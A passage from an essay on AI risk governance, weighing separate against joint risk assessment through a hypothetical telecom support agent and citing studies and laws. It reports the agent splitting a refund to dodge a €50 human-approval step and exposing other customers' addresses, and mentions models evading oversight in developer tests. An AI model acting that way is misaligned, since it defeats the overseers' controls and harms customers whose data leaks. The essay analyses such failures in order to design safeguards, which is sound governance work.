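The case for separate duties is stronger. Saeri and colleagues argue that measures by the companies and people who use a model would come too late, or be too small, to prevent the most severe harms. The experts in their study gave developers of general-purpose models, governments and standards bodies the highest responsibility for most risks, and considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. A telecom company lacks the staff and access to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so requiring it to try would produce mostly paperwork.

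But separate duties create gaps like the one around the €50 limit. The developer would need to tell the software company what its tests showed about the model evading oversight, and the software company would need to pass this on in a form the telecom company could use. A warning that the model sometimes divides a task to avoid an approval step would be enough to justify a cap on each claim. The telecom company would also need to report the split refund back, because the developer's other customers may have the same problem.

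The timing of assessment duties also matters. Slattery and colleagues found that 62 percent of the risks in their database arise after deployment and only 13 percent before it. But the Hugging Face break-in and the incidents in Anthropic's tests happened before deployers had a system to assess.

### What a joint assessment would catch

Some practitioners think the concerns have become too closely linked to assess separately. Tina Paikeday of Findem, a company that sells hiring software, told TechTarget that keeping security and responsible AI apart is "a liability". Saeri and colleagues suggest that different risks can share a cause. A single model can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so one safeguard on the model may reduce several risks. Pressure to release products before competitors do can also lead companies to cut back on every kind of testing.

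The telecom agent shows how far this argument applies, since only two of its four problems came from giving it too much freedom. The company could let the agent see only the account of the customer it is talking to, which should stop it from revealing other customers' addresses. It could also cap the total refund for each claim at €50 unless a person approves more, which should stop the split payments. Neither change would help the customers who wrote in Hindi or correct the price list.

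A joint assessment can also reveal that fixing one problem makes another worse, in cases where separate teams might each report success. The cap sends more claims to human staff. If they answer English claims within a day but take four days to answer Hindi ones because few staff read Hindi, the company has improved control over the agent but created a new inequality.

They could at least share their evidence. A log of each request, its language, the amount owed, the payments made and the accounts the agent opened would be enough to find all four problems and identify the customers who are owed money. The log would contain personal data, so the company would have to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

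Although these problems share evidence, they are not interchangeable. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, who took part in the Delphi study and co-founded an AI governance company, told TechTarget that a perfectly secure model may still be the wrong tool for deciding whom to hire.

### The evidence that one concern displaces another

Domino and Weedon describe a change in public debate but do not measure its effect on rights work. TechTarget likewise asserts that governments respond faster to security threats than to unfairness or job losses. Its main example is a US executive order, issued after a scare about cyberattacks, on early government access to advanced models. One quick response to a security threat does not show that work on fairness slowed.

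The coverage studies fit poorly with the idea that attention to some AI risks displaces attention to others. Privacy is among the risks that governance documents cover most. Interacting AI agents, AI welfare, environmental harm and concentration of power are among those they cover least, so the neglected risks include both present and future concerns. A count taken at one time also cannot show whether attention to one risk rose as attention to another fell.

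The Delphi study cannot settle the matter either. When the researchers asked each expert to name three top concerns, 26.8 percent included weapons and cyberattacks. The limit of three forced experts to leave out other risks. When they rated risks one at a time, they gave all of them a substantial probability of catastrophe.

Recent legislation looks more like concern about catastrophic risk displacing other concerns, though the reported reasons don't include a decision to deal with catastrophes first. Colorado dropped its duties on algorithmic discrimination in May 2026 because of complaints that its law was too prescriptive, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems by at least a year because European standards were delayed. Meanwhile, California's law on catastrophic risk took effect and the EU kept to its dates for general-purpose models. In 2024, NIST did the opposite by including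 bias in its profile for generative AI and leaving out loss of control.

Present harms are still not rare. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists 115 incidents of unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, 193 of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and 253 in which AI lacked the necessary capability or robustness. These counts are no basis for ranking the harms, because an entry may involve one person or millions. They do show that a regulator who waited for catastrophic risks to be resolved before acting on present harms would leave many people unprotected.

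One concern would most plausibly displace another by competing with it for staff and money. An official who spends a week checking a developer's safety report cannot spend that week on a complaint about refunds. Budgets, staffing and case records from before and after a new duty begins would therefore be better evidence than headlines or counts of documents. The European Commission's AI Office would be a good place to look, because it must now both enforce the rules for the most capable models and supervise many of the everyday systems their developers build on them.
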